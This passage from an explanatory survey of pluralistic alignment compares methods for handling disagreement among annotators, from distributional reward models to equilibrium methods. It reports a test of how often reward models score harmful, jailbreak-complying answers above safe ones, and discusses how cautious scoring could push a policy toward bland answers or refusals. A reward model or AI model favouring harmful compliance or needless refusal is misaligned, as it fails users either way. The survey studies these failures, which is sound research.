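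In the original data, the prompt usually indicated which standard the annotators had applied. Most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the reward models learned to apply the matching standard to each kind of prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, which made the conflict between standards stronger than in the data developers ordinarily use. GPT-3.5 was also a noisy annotator, agreeing with the human labels 63 per cent of the time when it applied the same standard.

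On the relabelled data, r² in the mean-and-variance form was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for both together. In the categorical form it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both forms had their lowest r² on the combined data, so they detected the conflict without any record of the standards. But the two forms gave very different values for the same data, so a single r² is hard to interpret without another to compare it with.

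The jailbreak test used 187 pairs of answers, each with one safe answer and one that complied with the harmful request. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher. Risk-averse scoring ranks answers by the 1st percentile of their score distribution, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution. A harmful answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −1.33, while a refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores −0.20, so the refusal ranks higher.

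| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

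Without risk-averse scoring, both forms of the distributional model favoured harmful answers more often than the standard reward model did. With it, the categorical form cut failures from 47 pairs to 25 but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. The mean-and-variance form cut them only to 38, and with so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

Optimising a policy against the 1st percentile would favour answers with a high estimated 1st-percentile score, including answers whose spread the reward model had underestimated. This experiment cannot show how often that would happen, because it did not involve training a policy. Developers who know which standard each annotator applied have a simpler option. They can, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine the scores explicitly. Distributional preference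 learning is more useful when nobody recorded the standard, or when annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

### Learning the spread from ratings

Inferring the spread of preferences from comparisons is difficult because each comparison shows only which response is preferred. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses absolute ratings instead. Its reward model predicts 19 percentiles of the rating distribution, from the 5th to the 95th, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and truthfulness.

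Quantile regression estimates each percentile by penalising overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 5th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for a guess 1 point too high and 0.05 for a guess 1 point too low. The average penalty is lowest when 5 per cent of ratings fall below the guess. Suppose 70 per cent of raters give an answer 0.9 and 30 per cent give it 0.1. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts 0.66, a rating nobody gave. Quantile regression predicts 0.1 for percentiles below the 30th and 0.9 for those above.

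A second network sets the weight of each attribute based on the prompt. The program then uses these weights to average the attributes' 5th percentiles, then their 10th percentiles, and so on. This step can hide disagreement between attributes. If an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness at every percentile, equal weights give 0.5 at every percentile, with no spread. The method therefore keeps variation within an attribute but may miss the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that the jailbreak experiment exploited.

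Dorka built the quantile model on an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model from the project behind RLHF Workflow. On RewardBench, the original model scored 83.6 and the quantile model scored 91.2. ArmoRM, which has a similar design but predicts one value per attribute, scored 90.8, so most of the gain probably comes from the attribute ratings. On safety, the quantile model scored slightly lower than ArmoRM, at 91.1 against 92.2.

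RewardBench uses only a single score for each answer, so it does not test the distribution directly. Dorka's second experiment does. He trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's dialogue prompts. One maximised the average predicted rating r. The other maximised the average of

−exp(−λ · r)

which makes low ratings count for more. With λ = 5, an answer that half the raters give 0 and half give 1 counts the same as one that everybody gives 0.14. The risk-averse policy ended with higher ratings from the 5th to the 25th percentile, and its average rating was about the same as the other policy's.

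The same quantile model produced both the training reward and the final ratings, so the result shows that training raised the intended score, not that people saw fewer bad answers. The spread of the model's predictions is also an imperfect measure of human disagreement, because it reflects how much ratings vary between answers the network represents similarly. Dorka did not train the model on conflicting labels for the same answer, leaving that to future work.

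### Comparing good and bad answers as groups

Alignment by optimal transport deals with how scores vary across many answers rather than how opinions vary about one answer. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) requires the rewards of preferred answers to stochastically dominate those of rejected answers. This means that the 10th percentile of preferred answers' scores should be above the 10th percentile of rejected answers' scores, and likewise at every other percentile.

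The reward here is the policy's own log-ratio, log(π(y)/π₀(y)), as in DPO. For a batch of n preferred and n rejected answers, the program sorts each group's rewards from lowest to highest. Writing u₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th lowest reward in the preferred group and v₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th lowest in the rejected group, the loss is

(1/n) · Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−β · (u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎)))

This is the DPO loss with different pairs. Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching two distributions with the smallest total penalty. For single numbers and a penalty of this shape, matching in sorted order gives that minimum.

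Suppose that on three prompts the preferred answers have rewards of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.9, and the rejected ones have 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. DPO works hardest on the first prompt, where the preferred answer is behind by 0.4. Sorting each group separately gives 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5 against −0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so the preferred group is ahead at every position. Stochastic dominance is therefore a weaker requirement than getting each pair right, and a policy that gets each pair right satisfies it. It also doesn't require the preferred and rejected answers to share a prompt, so developers can use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers. Melnyk and colleagues also have a version for paired data, which requires the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one to be higher under the policy than under the reference model at every percentile.

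They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 pairs. With GPT-4 as the judge, the unpaired version scored 31.3 per cent on AlpacaEval and the paired version 29.9, compared with 27.7 for IPO, 27.4 for DPO and 17.1 for the starting model. Results on six other benchmarks were close to those of the other methods. On school mathematics, for example, the unpaired version scored 51.8 per cent and DPO 52.0.

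These results suggest that the sorted loss is a good alternative to DPO for average quality, but they are not evidence that it protects people with minority preferences. The training data already labels which answers are preferred, so any disagreement behind those labels is lost.

### Training for the worst-served group

A more direct way to protect a minority is to measure how well the policy serves each group and improve the worst result. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this with the DPO loss. Writing L_g(π) for the loss on the comparisons from group g, they solve

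min over π, max over α, of Σ_g α_g · L_g(π)

The weights α_g are at least zero and add up to one. Researchers describe problems of this form as a game between the policy and a hypothetical adversary. Here the adversary controls only the weights, and sets them to make the weighted loss as large as possible. It does this by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the policy has to reduce the largest group loss.

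In practice the weights change gradually. After each step, the program multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of the product of its loss and a step size, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two groups start with equal weights, have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, and the step size is 0.5, one round changes the weights to 0.44 and 0.56. After ten rounds with the same losses, they would be 0.08 and 0.92. The program also corrects for group size, so a group is not disadvantaged by having few comparisons.

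Because the prompt names the group, the policy can answer each group differently. Without limits on the network, the data or the training time, the policy could give every group its own best answers, and worst-case training would have the same optimum as ordinary training. Ramesh and colleagues prove a result of this kind. Any benefit must therefore come from those limits, which force the policy to serve some groups better than others. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when the groups are of similar size and difficulty.

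Synthetic tests over 20 seeds compared group robust training with giving small groups more weight. The two methods performed most similarly when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, weighting by size had no effect, but group robust training still lowered the worst group's loss.

They also fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Each country's most popular option counted as the preferred answer, and another option, chosen at random, as the rejected one. Over five seeds, the IPO version of the method had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than ordinary IPO, and a narrower gap between the best- and worst-served countries. These measures do not show how much the better-served countries lost, and Ramesh and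 colleagues warn that the objective may be too conservative and reduce average performance. The setup also does not protect minorities within a country, since an option that 40 per cent of its people chose could still be the rejected answer, and it does not aim to reproduce the whole split of opinion.

The group with the highest loss may not be the worst served. A group whose members split 50/50 on every pair has a loss of at least 0.69, however well the policy represents it, while a group that splits 90/10 can have a loss as low as 0.33. The adversary would keep putting weight on the evenly split group even when there was nothing more to learn from it.

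Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use rewards instead of losses and train one policy for everybody. They first show that a single reward model is inadequate because it learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. Its error for a group therefore has a lower limit, which is higher for smaller groups and for those with more distinctive preferences. With two groups, the limit for each is proportional to the difference between their preferences multiplied by the other group's share of the population. The limit for a 10 per cent minority is therefore nine times that for the 90 per cent majority.

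In an experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text of any length, while the minority wanted short text of any tone. A policy trained with a single reward model wrote very positive text but did not keep it short. A review can be both short and positive, so training with a single reward model failed a minority that the policy could have satisfied with little sacrifice.

Chakraborty and colleagues replace the single reward model with a mixture of several. An algorithm called expectation–maximisation alternates between estimating which reward model best explains each part of the data and refitting each reward model to its part. The policy then solves

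max over π, min over u, of [average reward r_u of π's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)]

where r_u is the reward model for group u. The adversary controls which group's reward model scores the policy. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this worked better than single-reward RLHF on GPT-2 and on a 7-billion-parameter model.

One weakness is that scores from different reward models may not be comparable. Suppose there is no KL penalty and the two groups' reward models perfectly recover the preferences in the 70/30 example. If both models score B at 0, A scores 1 for the majority and −10 for the minority, so B has the better worst-case score. If both score A at 0, B scores −1 for the majority and 10 for the minority, so A has the better worst-case score. Both versions fit the data equally well because Bradley–Terry determines only the differences between scores.

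Measuring how far each group falls short of its own ideal policy removes this ambiguity. Chakraborty and colleagues define such a shortfall for their theorem. In the example, A gives the minority a shortfall of 10 and B gives the majority a shortfall of 1, so a policy that chooses B about 91 per cent of the time minimises the larger average shortfall. The comparison still requires both groups' rewards to be on the same scale, and learned rewards may not be, because a reward model learns larger gaps for people who choose consistently, who are not always the people with the most at stake.

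### Preparing for a different population

A policy may also serve people whose preferences differ from those of its annotators. Distributionally robust DPO prepares for this without any group labels. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, solve

min over π, max over P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ, of the average DPO loss under P

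P₀ is the distribution of the training data, D measures how far another distribution P is from it, and ρ is the largest distance allowed. The adversary can choose any distribution of prompts, answers and labels within that distance.

In one version, D is the KL divergence, and the adversary changes how common each kind of comparison is. Suppose the policy has a loss of 0.2 on 90 per cent of the data and 2 on the other 10 per cent, for an average of 0.38. A limit of about 0.09 nats lets the adversary raise the share of difficult comparisons from 10 to 25 per cent, and the average loss to 0.65. Training therefore puts more weight on improving the policy on those comparisons. This adversary can't add a kind of comparison that is missing from the data, because the KL divergence would be infinite. The other version uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to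 turn one distribution into another, and lets the adversary make small changes to the comparisons themselves.

Developers can apply the same idea to standard RLHF by minimising the reward model's worst-case loss. According to Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, Mandal and colleagues (2025) developed robust versions of both RLHF and DPO at about the same time. They limit the adversary by total variation distance, which is the share of probability it can move. In the example, a limit of 0.1 would let the adversary raise the share of difficult comparisons from 10 to 20 per cent, which would raise the average loss to 0.56.

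Protection against unknown shifts requires more data. For a simplified class of policies, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues prove that the error in the policy's parameters falls in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times as many needed at the usual statistical rate of n^(−1/2).

In the experiments, ordinary DPO did worse when the training and test rewards differed, and the robust versions held up better. In the larger tests, on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, ArmoRM labelled the training pairs and other reward objectives supplied the test scores, so the shift was from one set of automatic criteria to another. The preferences of people in a different country, or of the same people five years later, may differ in ways that these criteria do not capture. The developer must also choose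 ρ without knowing how large the real shift will be.

### What comparisons can reveal about groups

Group robust training requires a label showing which group each comparison came from, and many datasets don't have one. Even when a dataset has labels, they may record the wrong groups. Country labels, for example, don't help if the important division is between experts and beginners.

Inferring the groups, as MaxMin-RLHF does, requires several comparisons from each annotator. Someone with a firm opinion keeps choosing the same kind of answer, but one comparison per annotator can't separate firm disagreement from general wavering. Developers must also decide how many groups to look for. If they choose too few, a small minority will share a reward model with another group.

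Distributional preference learning needs no groups, but its spreads depend on assumptions about how people choose. Its loss treats the scores of two answers as independent draws, although the same person judges both. Suppose half the population values answer A at 10 and answer B at 9, while the other half values A at 0 and B at −1. Opinions of both answers vary widely, but everybody prefers A. Independent draws from these distributions would put A ahead only 75 per cent of the time, so the model must learn much narrower spreads to fit the unanimous preference for A. The method can therefore detect disagreement about which answer is better, but not about how good both answers are.

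The same model also counts annotators' carelessness as variation in preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues include noise in their definition of hidden context, so a low r² may mean that annotators hold conflicting values or that they were tired. These call for very different responses, so a developer has to read some of the disputed answers, as Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend.

### Whether caution makes answers bland

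Risk-averse scoring favours answers that nobody dislikes. For example, one answer might get 0.9 from 70 per cent of raters and 0.1 from the other 30 per cent, while another gets 0.5 from everybody. The first has the higher average, 0.66, but its 5th percentile is 0.1, so risk-averse scoring ranks the second higher. Over thousands of prompts, this could teach a policy to avoid jokes, opinions and specific advice. Refusing to answer is also safe if people find refusals only a little annoying.

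Risk-averse scoring can harm the minority it is supposed to protect. In the Pell Grant example, suppose that 20 per cent of students gain 10 from reading about the grant, 80 per cent lose 1, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 on average, but its 1st percentile is −1, so risk-averse scoring leaves it out, as ordinary preference learning does. A penalty on disagreement works well against jailbreaks because the disputed answers are harmful, but it also removes disputed answers that are valuable to a few people.

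The experiments provide little evidence on whether caution makes answers bland. Risk-averse scoring lowered the mean-and-variance model's accuracy on helpfulness from 68.4 to 66.4 per cent and left the categorical model's unchanged, while Dorka's cautious policy kept about the same average rating. These results suggest there was no large loss of general helpfulness, but they don't show whether the answers became vaguer or the policy refused more often.

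Worst-case training across groups has a related drawback. Suppose 99 per cent of people gain 10 from an answer and 1 per cent lose 1, while the alternative scores 0 for everyone. The answer's average gain is 9.89, but a strict max–min rule rejects it because the worst-off group does better under the alternative. Ramesh and colleagues therefore offer a version of their objective with a setting that trades some worst-case protection for better average performance. They leave open how to choose that setting for a particular use.

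## The case for reproducing a population's split of opinion

Training a policy to guard against the worst outcome can stop it from giving an answer that most people like, and training it to maximise an average score can stop it from giving one that a large minority prefers. Some researchers instead want the policy to reproduce the split, so that if 60 per cent of people prefer one answer and 40 per cent another, it gives the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent.

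### How standard RLHF loses a minority

Preference collapse occurs when a trained model virtually ignores a minority preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Preference collapse differs from entropy collapse, which repeated training can cause whether or not people disagree.

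If people split 60/40 between two answers, Bradley–Terry gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The RLHF optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(0.41/β), which is 1.5 at β = 1 and about 58 at β = 0.1. The table shows the resulting policy for three reference models.

| Reference model | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60/40 | 98/2 |
| 90/10 | 93/7 | 99.8/0.2 |
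| 10/90 | 14/86 | 86/14 |

A skewed reference model adds a bias to the exaggeration that a small β already causes. With the 90/10 reference, no value of β produces 60/40, because a very strong penalty leaves the policy at 90/10 and a weaker one moves it further from the true split. With the 10/90 reference and β = 1, the policy usually gives the less popular answer. According to a theorem in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), answers with equal rewards keep their proportions from the reference model. If the population is evenly divided, a policy trained from a 90/10 reference therefore stays at 90/10 whatever the penalty.

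Xiao and colleagues checked how skewed real reference models are by sampling two answers to each prompt. The reference models' relative probabilities for the two answers were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's splits were much more even. They suspect the skew comes from differences in length, since longer answers usually have much lower probabilities.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can express one opinion in many ways. A model might give one particular answer a much higher probability than another and still express the two opinions equally often. Survey questions with fixed options avoid this problem. Xiao and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of more than 99 per cent.

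### An objective whose optimum is the split

Preference matching, the remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose, starts from the desired policy and works back to the penalty. Suppose a prompt has k possible answers with rewards r₁ to rₖ. The target gives answer i the probability exp(rᵢ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For two answers this is the Bradley–Terry split. The task is to find a function R for which the target maximises

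Σᵢ πᵢ · (rᵢ + R(πᵢ))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. The derivative with respect to πᵢ must therefore be the same for every answer:

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ · R′(πᵢ) = constant

In the target, rᵢ equals log πᵢ + log Z. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant

The left-hand side is the derivative of π · R(π), so integrating and dividing by π gives

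R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants do not affect the optimum. C₁ adds the same amount for every policy, and C₂/π always averages to k · C₂. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so preference matching maximises

average reward + entropy

In the 60/40 example, with the less popular answer's reward set to 0, this objective equals 0.92 for a 60/40 policy, 0.90 for a 50/50 policy and 0.50 for a 98/2 policy. The entropy weight must be exactly 1, since a weight of 0.1 would make the 98/2 policy optimal again.

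The method needs a reward model that gets the size of the gaps between answers right, as well as their order. A reward model fitted to one label per pair can learn gaps that are far too wide, and the policy would then exaggerate the majority's share. The method also matches people's preferences between individual answers rather than the share of people who hold each opinion. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer tea to coffee, and three of the possible answers recommend tea while one recommends coffee. Each tea answer gets 1.5 times the probability of the coffee answer, so the policy recommends tea 82 per cent of the time.

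*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) offers a compromise between preference matching and the usual penalty. The KL penalty combines an entropy term, which spreads out the policy's probability, with a cross-entropy term, which favours answers that are likely under the reference model. Soft Preference Learning gives each term its own weight. If the entropy weight is a and the cross-entropy weight is b, the optimum is proportional to

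π₀^(b/a) · exp(r/a)

The training objective can give separate weights to the policy's entropy (a) and the reference model's log-probability (b). Standard RLHF sets both to β, while preference matching sets a to 1 and b to 0. Suppose people prefer one answer 60/40 and the reference model favours the same answer 90/10. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the trained policy splits 65/35, compared with 93/7 under the standard penalty at β = 1.

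### What preference matching needs on real text

Without a reference model, entropy favours nonsense, because meaningless strings of tokens vastly outnumber sensible answers. Suppose a prompt has a million sensible answers with a reward of 5 and a trillion meaningless ones with a reward of −5. Each sensible answer is about 22,000 times as likely as each meaningless one, but the target still gives meaningless text 98 per cent of the probability. When Xiao and colleagues applied plain preference matching to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, its perplexity, which measures how improbable the tokens are on average, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Natural text usually has a low perplexity.

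The conditional version of preference matching applies it only to answers whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it uses the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. The split is then correct among the answers above the threshold if the reward model is accurate for them.

The experiments used Anthropic's dialogue data, with PPO for both methods. To measure the mismatch, Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt and calculated the KL divergence between the policy's split and the reward model's. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1.

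| Training | Divergence from the reward model's split | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |

The best setting reduced the divergence by about 30 per cent, to about 1.57, but the policy was still far from matching the split. A model that always gave an answer with a 21 per cent share in the reward model's split would have about the same divergence. Answers more than doubled in length, perhaps because every extra token can add to the entropy bonus. Measured entropy fell, although the objective is meant to raise it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on answers that were already likely.

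The paper's largest gain, 41 per cent, came from OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1. In that experiment Xiao and colleagues divided the rewards by β before matching them, which turns a 60/40 preference into a 98/2 target. At β = 1 the gain for the same model was 24 per cent. The theorem is about whole answers and may not cover the program, which presumably applies the thresholds token by token, since hardly any answer of 250 tokens has a probability as high as 0.1. The measure compares the policy with a reward model, so it does not show whether the policy matched what people think.

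### Choosing the target before training

The idea of training a model towards a target distribution is older than preference matching. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) contrast it with reward maximisation, which scores one text at a time. They give the example of wanting half of a model's texts to mention women, a goal that such scores cannot express because no single text satisfies or violates it.

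Distribution matching starts by specifying a target distribution. If the original model mentions women in 20 per cent of its texts, the closest distribution that mentions them in 50 per cent multiplies the probability of those texts by 2.5 and that of all others by 0.625. Distributional policy gradients, a training algorithm, then samples texts from the policy and weights each one by its target probability divided by its current probability. If the target split between two answers is 60/40 and the policy's split is 90/10, the common answer has a weight of 0.67 and the rare one a weight of 4. Subtracting 1 gives −0.33 and 3, so the update moves probability towards the rare answer, and the updates average zero once the policy reaches 60/40. Korbak and colleagues found that this subtraction, borrowed from reinforcement learning, made training more stable with small batches and satisfied the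 constraints better.

They also prove that KL-penalised reinforcement learning is already a form of distribution matching, because it minimises KL(π ‖ q), where q is the RLHF optimum. Standard RLHF therefore has a target distribution, but nobody chooses it directly. The reward, the reference model and β determine it, and developers usually set β for other reasons.

Distributional policy gradients minimise the divergence in the other direction, KL(q ‖ π), which matters for minority opinions. If the target is 60/40 and the policy gives only the majority answer, KL(π ‖ q) is 0.51, but KL(q ‖ π) is infinite. Both directions have the same optimum when the policy can represent the target exactly. When it cannot, KL(q ‖ π) penalises dropping an opinion much more heavily than KL(π ‖ q) does. But an opinion that the policy almost never expresses rarely appears in the samples, which makes the updates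 noisy.

### Predicting an opinion, then answering from it

Group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO) separates the choice of opinion from the wording of the answer. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, call the opinion a belief, meaning how far someone agrees with a position. Writing x for the prompt, b for the belief and y for the answer, they split the policy into two parts:

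π(y | x) = Σ_b π(b | x) · π(y | b, x)

In GDPO, the policy first writes a special token that stands for a belief, such as "very bad job", and then an answer that expresses it. One part of the training loss moves the probabilities of the belief tokens towards the group's known split. The other part is a DPO loss that includes the belief in the prompt and favours an answer expressing that belief over one expressing another. In ordinary DPO, labels from people with opposing views push the policy in opposite directions on the same prompt. Including the belief puts those labels on different prompts, so they don't conflict.

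Yao and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into short dialogues and wrote answers for each opinion. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the true split and the split of belief tokens from the language model Pythia-2.8B. The distance is zero for a perfect match and, with natural logarithms, 0.07 between splits of 60/40 and 70/30 and 0.36 between 60/40 and 98/2.

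| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO moved the model away from the split it had learned in supervised fine-tuning. Its implicit rewards improved for majority preferences, but for minority preferences the preferred answer's reward stayed below the rejected answer's, and the gap grew. GDPO improved the rewards for both majority and minority preferences. It matches the split better mainly because of the loss on belief tokens, which trains the model directly on the correct proportions. When Yao and colleagues trained with only the DPO part of GDPO, the model did not match the split much better.

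Even when the split of belief tokens is correct, the split of answers may not be. GPT-4o judged that the US model's answer contained the opinion indicated by its belief token only 58 per cent of the time, though this was better than the 47 per cent for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

GDPO also needs data on people's stated opinions, and a separate model for each group. It worked on Amazon film reviews, where the star rating served as the belief, but most preference datasets contain nothing similar. A model can also match the split of opinion in a whole country but misrepresent the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other favour an option. A model that reverses these figures still matches the overall 50/50 split.

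### A set of reward models that votes like the population

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with several weighted ones. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score one answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, the models that score A higher should have a combined weight of 0.7. The method requires several annotators per pair, but no record of who they were.

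The set of reward models can be small. If k annotators are drawn at random and each reward model exactly copies one annotator's preferences, the expected squared error on any pair is at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, that limit is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points, regardless of population size. In practice nobody knows any annotator's full preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even when the true vote shares are known.

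The method instead adds reward models one at a time. The first learns the vote shares, each later one learns the errors that remain, and the method then readjusts all the weights. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models built from Llama-3-8B were better calibrated than any single reward model that assigns all the probability to one response could be. On a pair that splits opinion 70/30, such a single model has a squared error of at least 0.09. This is a weak baseline, because a Bradley–Terry model can predict 70 per cent for the same pair from the size of the gap between the two rewards. Unlike a single Bradley–Terry model, the set provides several separate rankings, each of which can be used to train its own policy.

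A developer can sample one of these policies in proportion to its weight. Even if a small β makes each policy give its most likely answer almost every time, the mixture roughly keeps the population's split of opinion. The developer could also show users answers from all the policies, or let each user choose one.

The rankings may not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose the population splits 50/50 on each of two questions. The vote shares are the same whether two camps disagree about both questions or opinions on one are unrelated to opinions on the other, so a calibrated set could contain combinations of views that hardly anyone holds. Vote shares for pairs of answers also don't determine how many people would rank each answer first when there are three or more, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge.

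### Whether the match extends to new questions

A model that only memorises surveys would be of little use, since the surveys already exist. Yao and colleagues created all their US dialogues from 469 questions, so their results provide little evidence about new subjects. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested generalisation more directly by training Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the share of people who gave each answer in US opinion polls.

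Jo measured Wasserstein distance, which counts confusion between distant options, such as "top priority" and "lower priority", more heavily than confusion between neighbouring ones. The average distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions held back for testing. Raising the sampling temperature by the same amount on every question, which makes a model less confident without changing the order of its answers, reduced the original distance to 0.17, so overconfidence explains only part of the original mismatch.

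Training on one topic nearly always improved the match on others. The gains were largest between related subjects, such as from politics to trust in institutions. Open-ended questions were harder. On questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which 100 people answered briefly in their own words, training improved the match by only 7 percentage points, and it remained poor.

The training also had side effects. After training on opinion polls, the model did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After *Family Feud*, it did better on that test, but it cut short about a third of its stories and often told jokes without a punchline. The very short answers in the training data may have caused this, rather than matching a distribution. Jo tested only one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

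### Facts, and the person who asks once

Reproducing a split of opinion is a poor goal when a question has a correct answer. If 10 per cent of annotators choose a wrong answer, preference matching gives that answer 10 per cent of the time. Standard RLHF with β = 0.1 and a reference model that favours neither answer gives it about once in 3.5 billion answers. Amplifying the majority is useful when the minority has made a mistake. Xiao and colleagues therefore require matching only for prompts where the answer depends on personal opinion. Someone then has to decide which prompts those are, and many questions mix fact and opinion. Whether a vaccine should be compulsory, for example, depends partly on evidence about its safety and partly on values.

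Even for factual questions, developers may want variety among the correct answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that entropy can fall during training without any loss of this variety, because wrong answers usually vary several times more than correct ones. If the correct answers have an entropy of 2 and the wrong ones 6, raising accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent lowers the weighted average entropy from 4 to 2.4, even if the correct answers stay just as varied. The paper proposes a conditional KL penalty that protects the variety of correct answers while letting accuracy rise. In the paper's mathematics tests, this penalty worked better than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

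Another difficulty on matters of opinion is that each user usually sees only one answer. Suppose the population splits 60/40 and the policy knows nothing about the user. A policy that always gives the majority answer satisfies 60 per cent of users, while one that matches the split satisfies 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Matching gives minority users their preferred answer 40 per cent of the time, but it also gives majority users the minority answer 40 per cent of the time.

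Matching a population's split of opinion makes more sense when many answers are used together, as when researchers simulate a survey or a writer wants varied ideas. For a single user, Wu and Bodhwani distinguish two other aims. A model can describe the range of views people hold, or it can follow a perspective the user has specified. Either may serve the user better than an opinion drawn at random. Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than reproducing the population's views. They add that neutral wording can hide bias and that refusing too often makes a model less useful.

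## The case for seeking an equilibrium when preferences run in circles

Halpern and colleagues use several reward models because no single ranking of answers matches every vote share. Majorities can even form a cycle, in which every answer loses to some other answer. Equilibrium methods look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, a goal from game theory that still makes sense when there is a cycle.

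### How majorities form a cycle

Suppose people ask where to spend a weekend, and the policy can recommend a beach, a city or the mountains. Forty per cent of people rank them beach, city, mountains; 35 per cent rank them city, mountains, beach; and 25 per cent rank them mountains, beach, city. Each person's ranking is consistent, but most people prefer the beach to the city, most prefer the city to the mountains, and most prefer the mountains to the beach. The table gives the share of people who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

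| | Beach | City | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | – | 65% | 40% |
| City | 35% | – | 75% |
| Mountains | 60% | 25% | – |

To agree with these majorities, a reward model would have to score the beach higher than the city, the city higher than the mountains, and the mountains higher than the beach, which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when everyone has a strict ranking, a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair exactly when the majorities form no such cycle.

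Developers can still fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to these comparisons. With equal numbers of each pair, the model gives the city a score of 0.34, the beach 0.27 and the mountains 0, because the city has the highest average win rate, 55 per cent. If β is small enough, a language model trained with standard RLHF then recommends the city almost every time, although 65 per cent of people prefer the beach to the city.

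### A game between two policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads two answers and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. They then treat training as a game. Two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and a randomly chosen person picks the better answer. Writing P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that policy π wins, the aim is to solve

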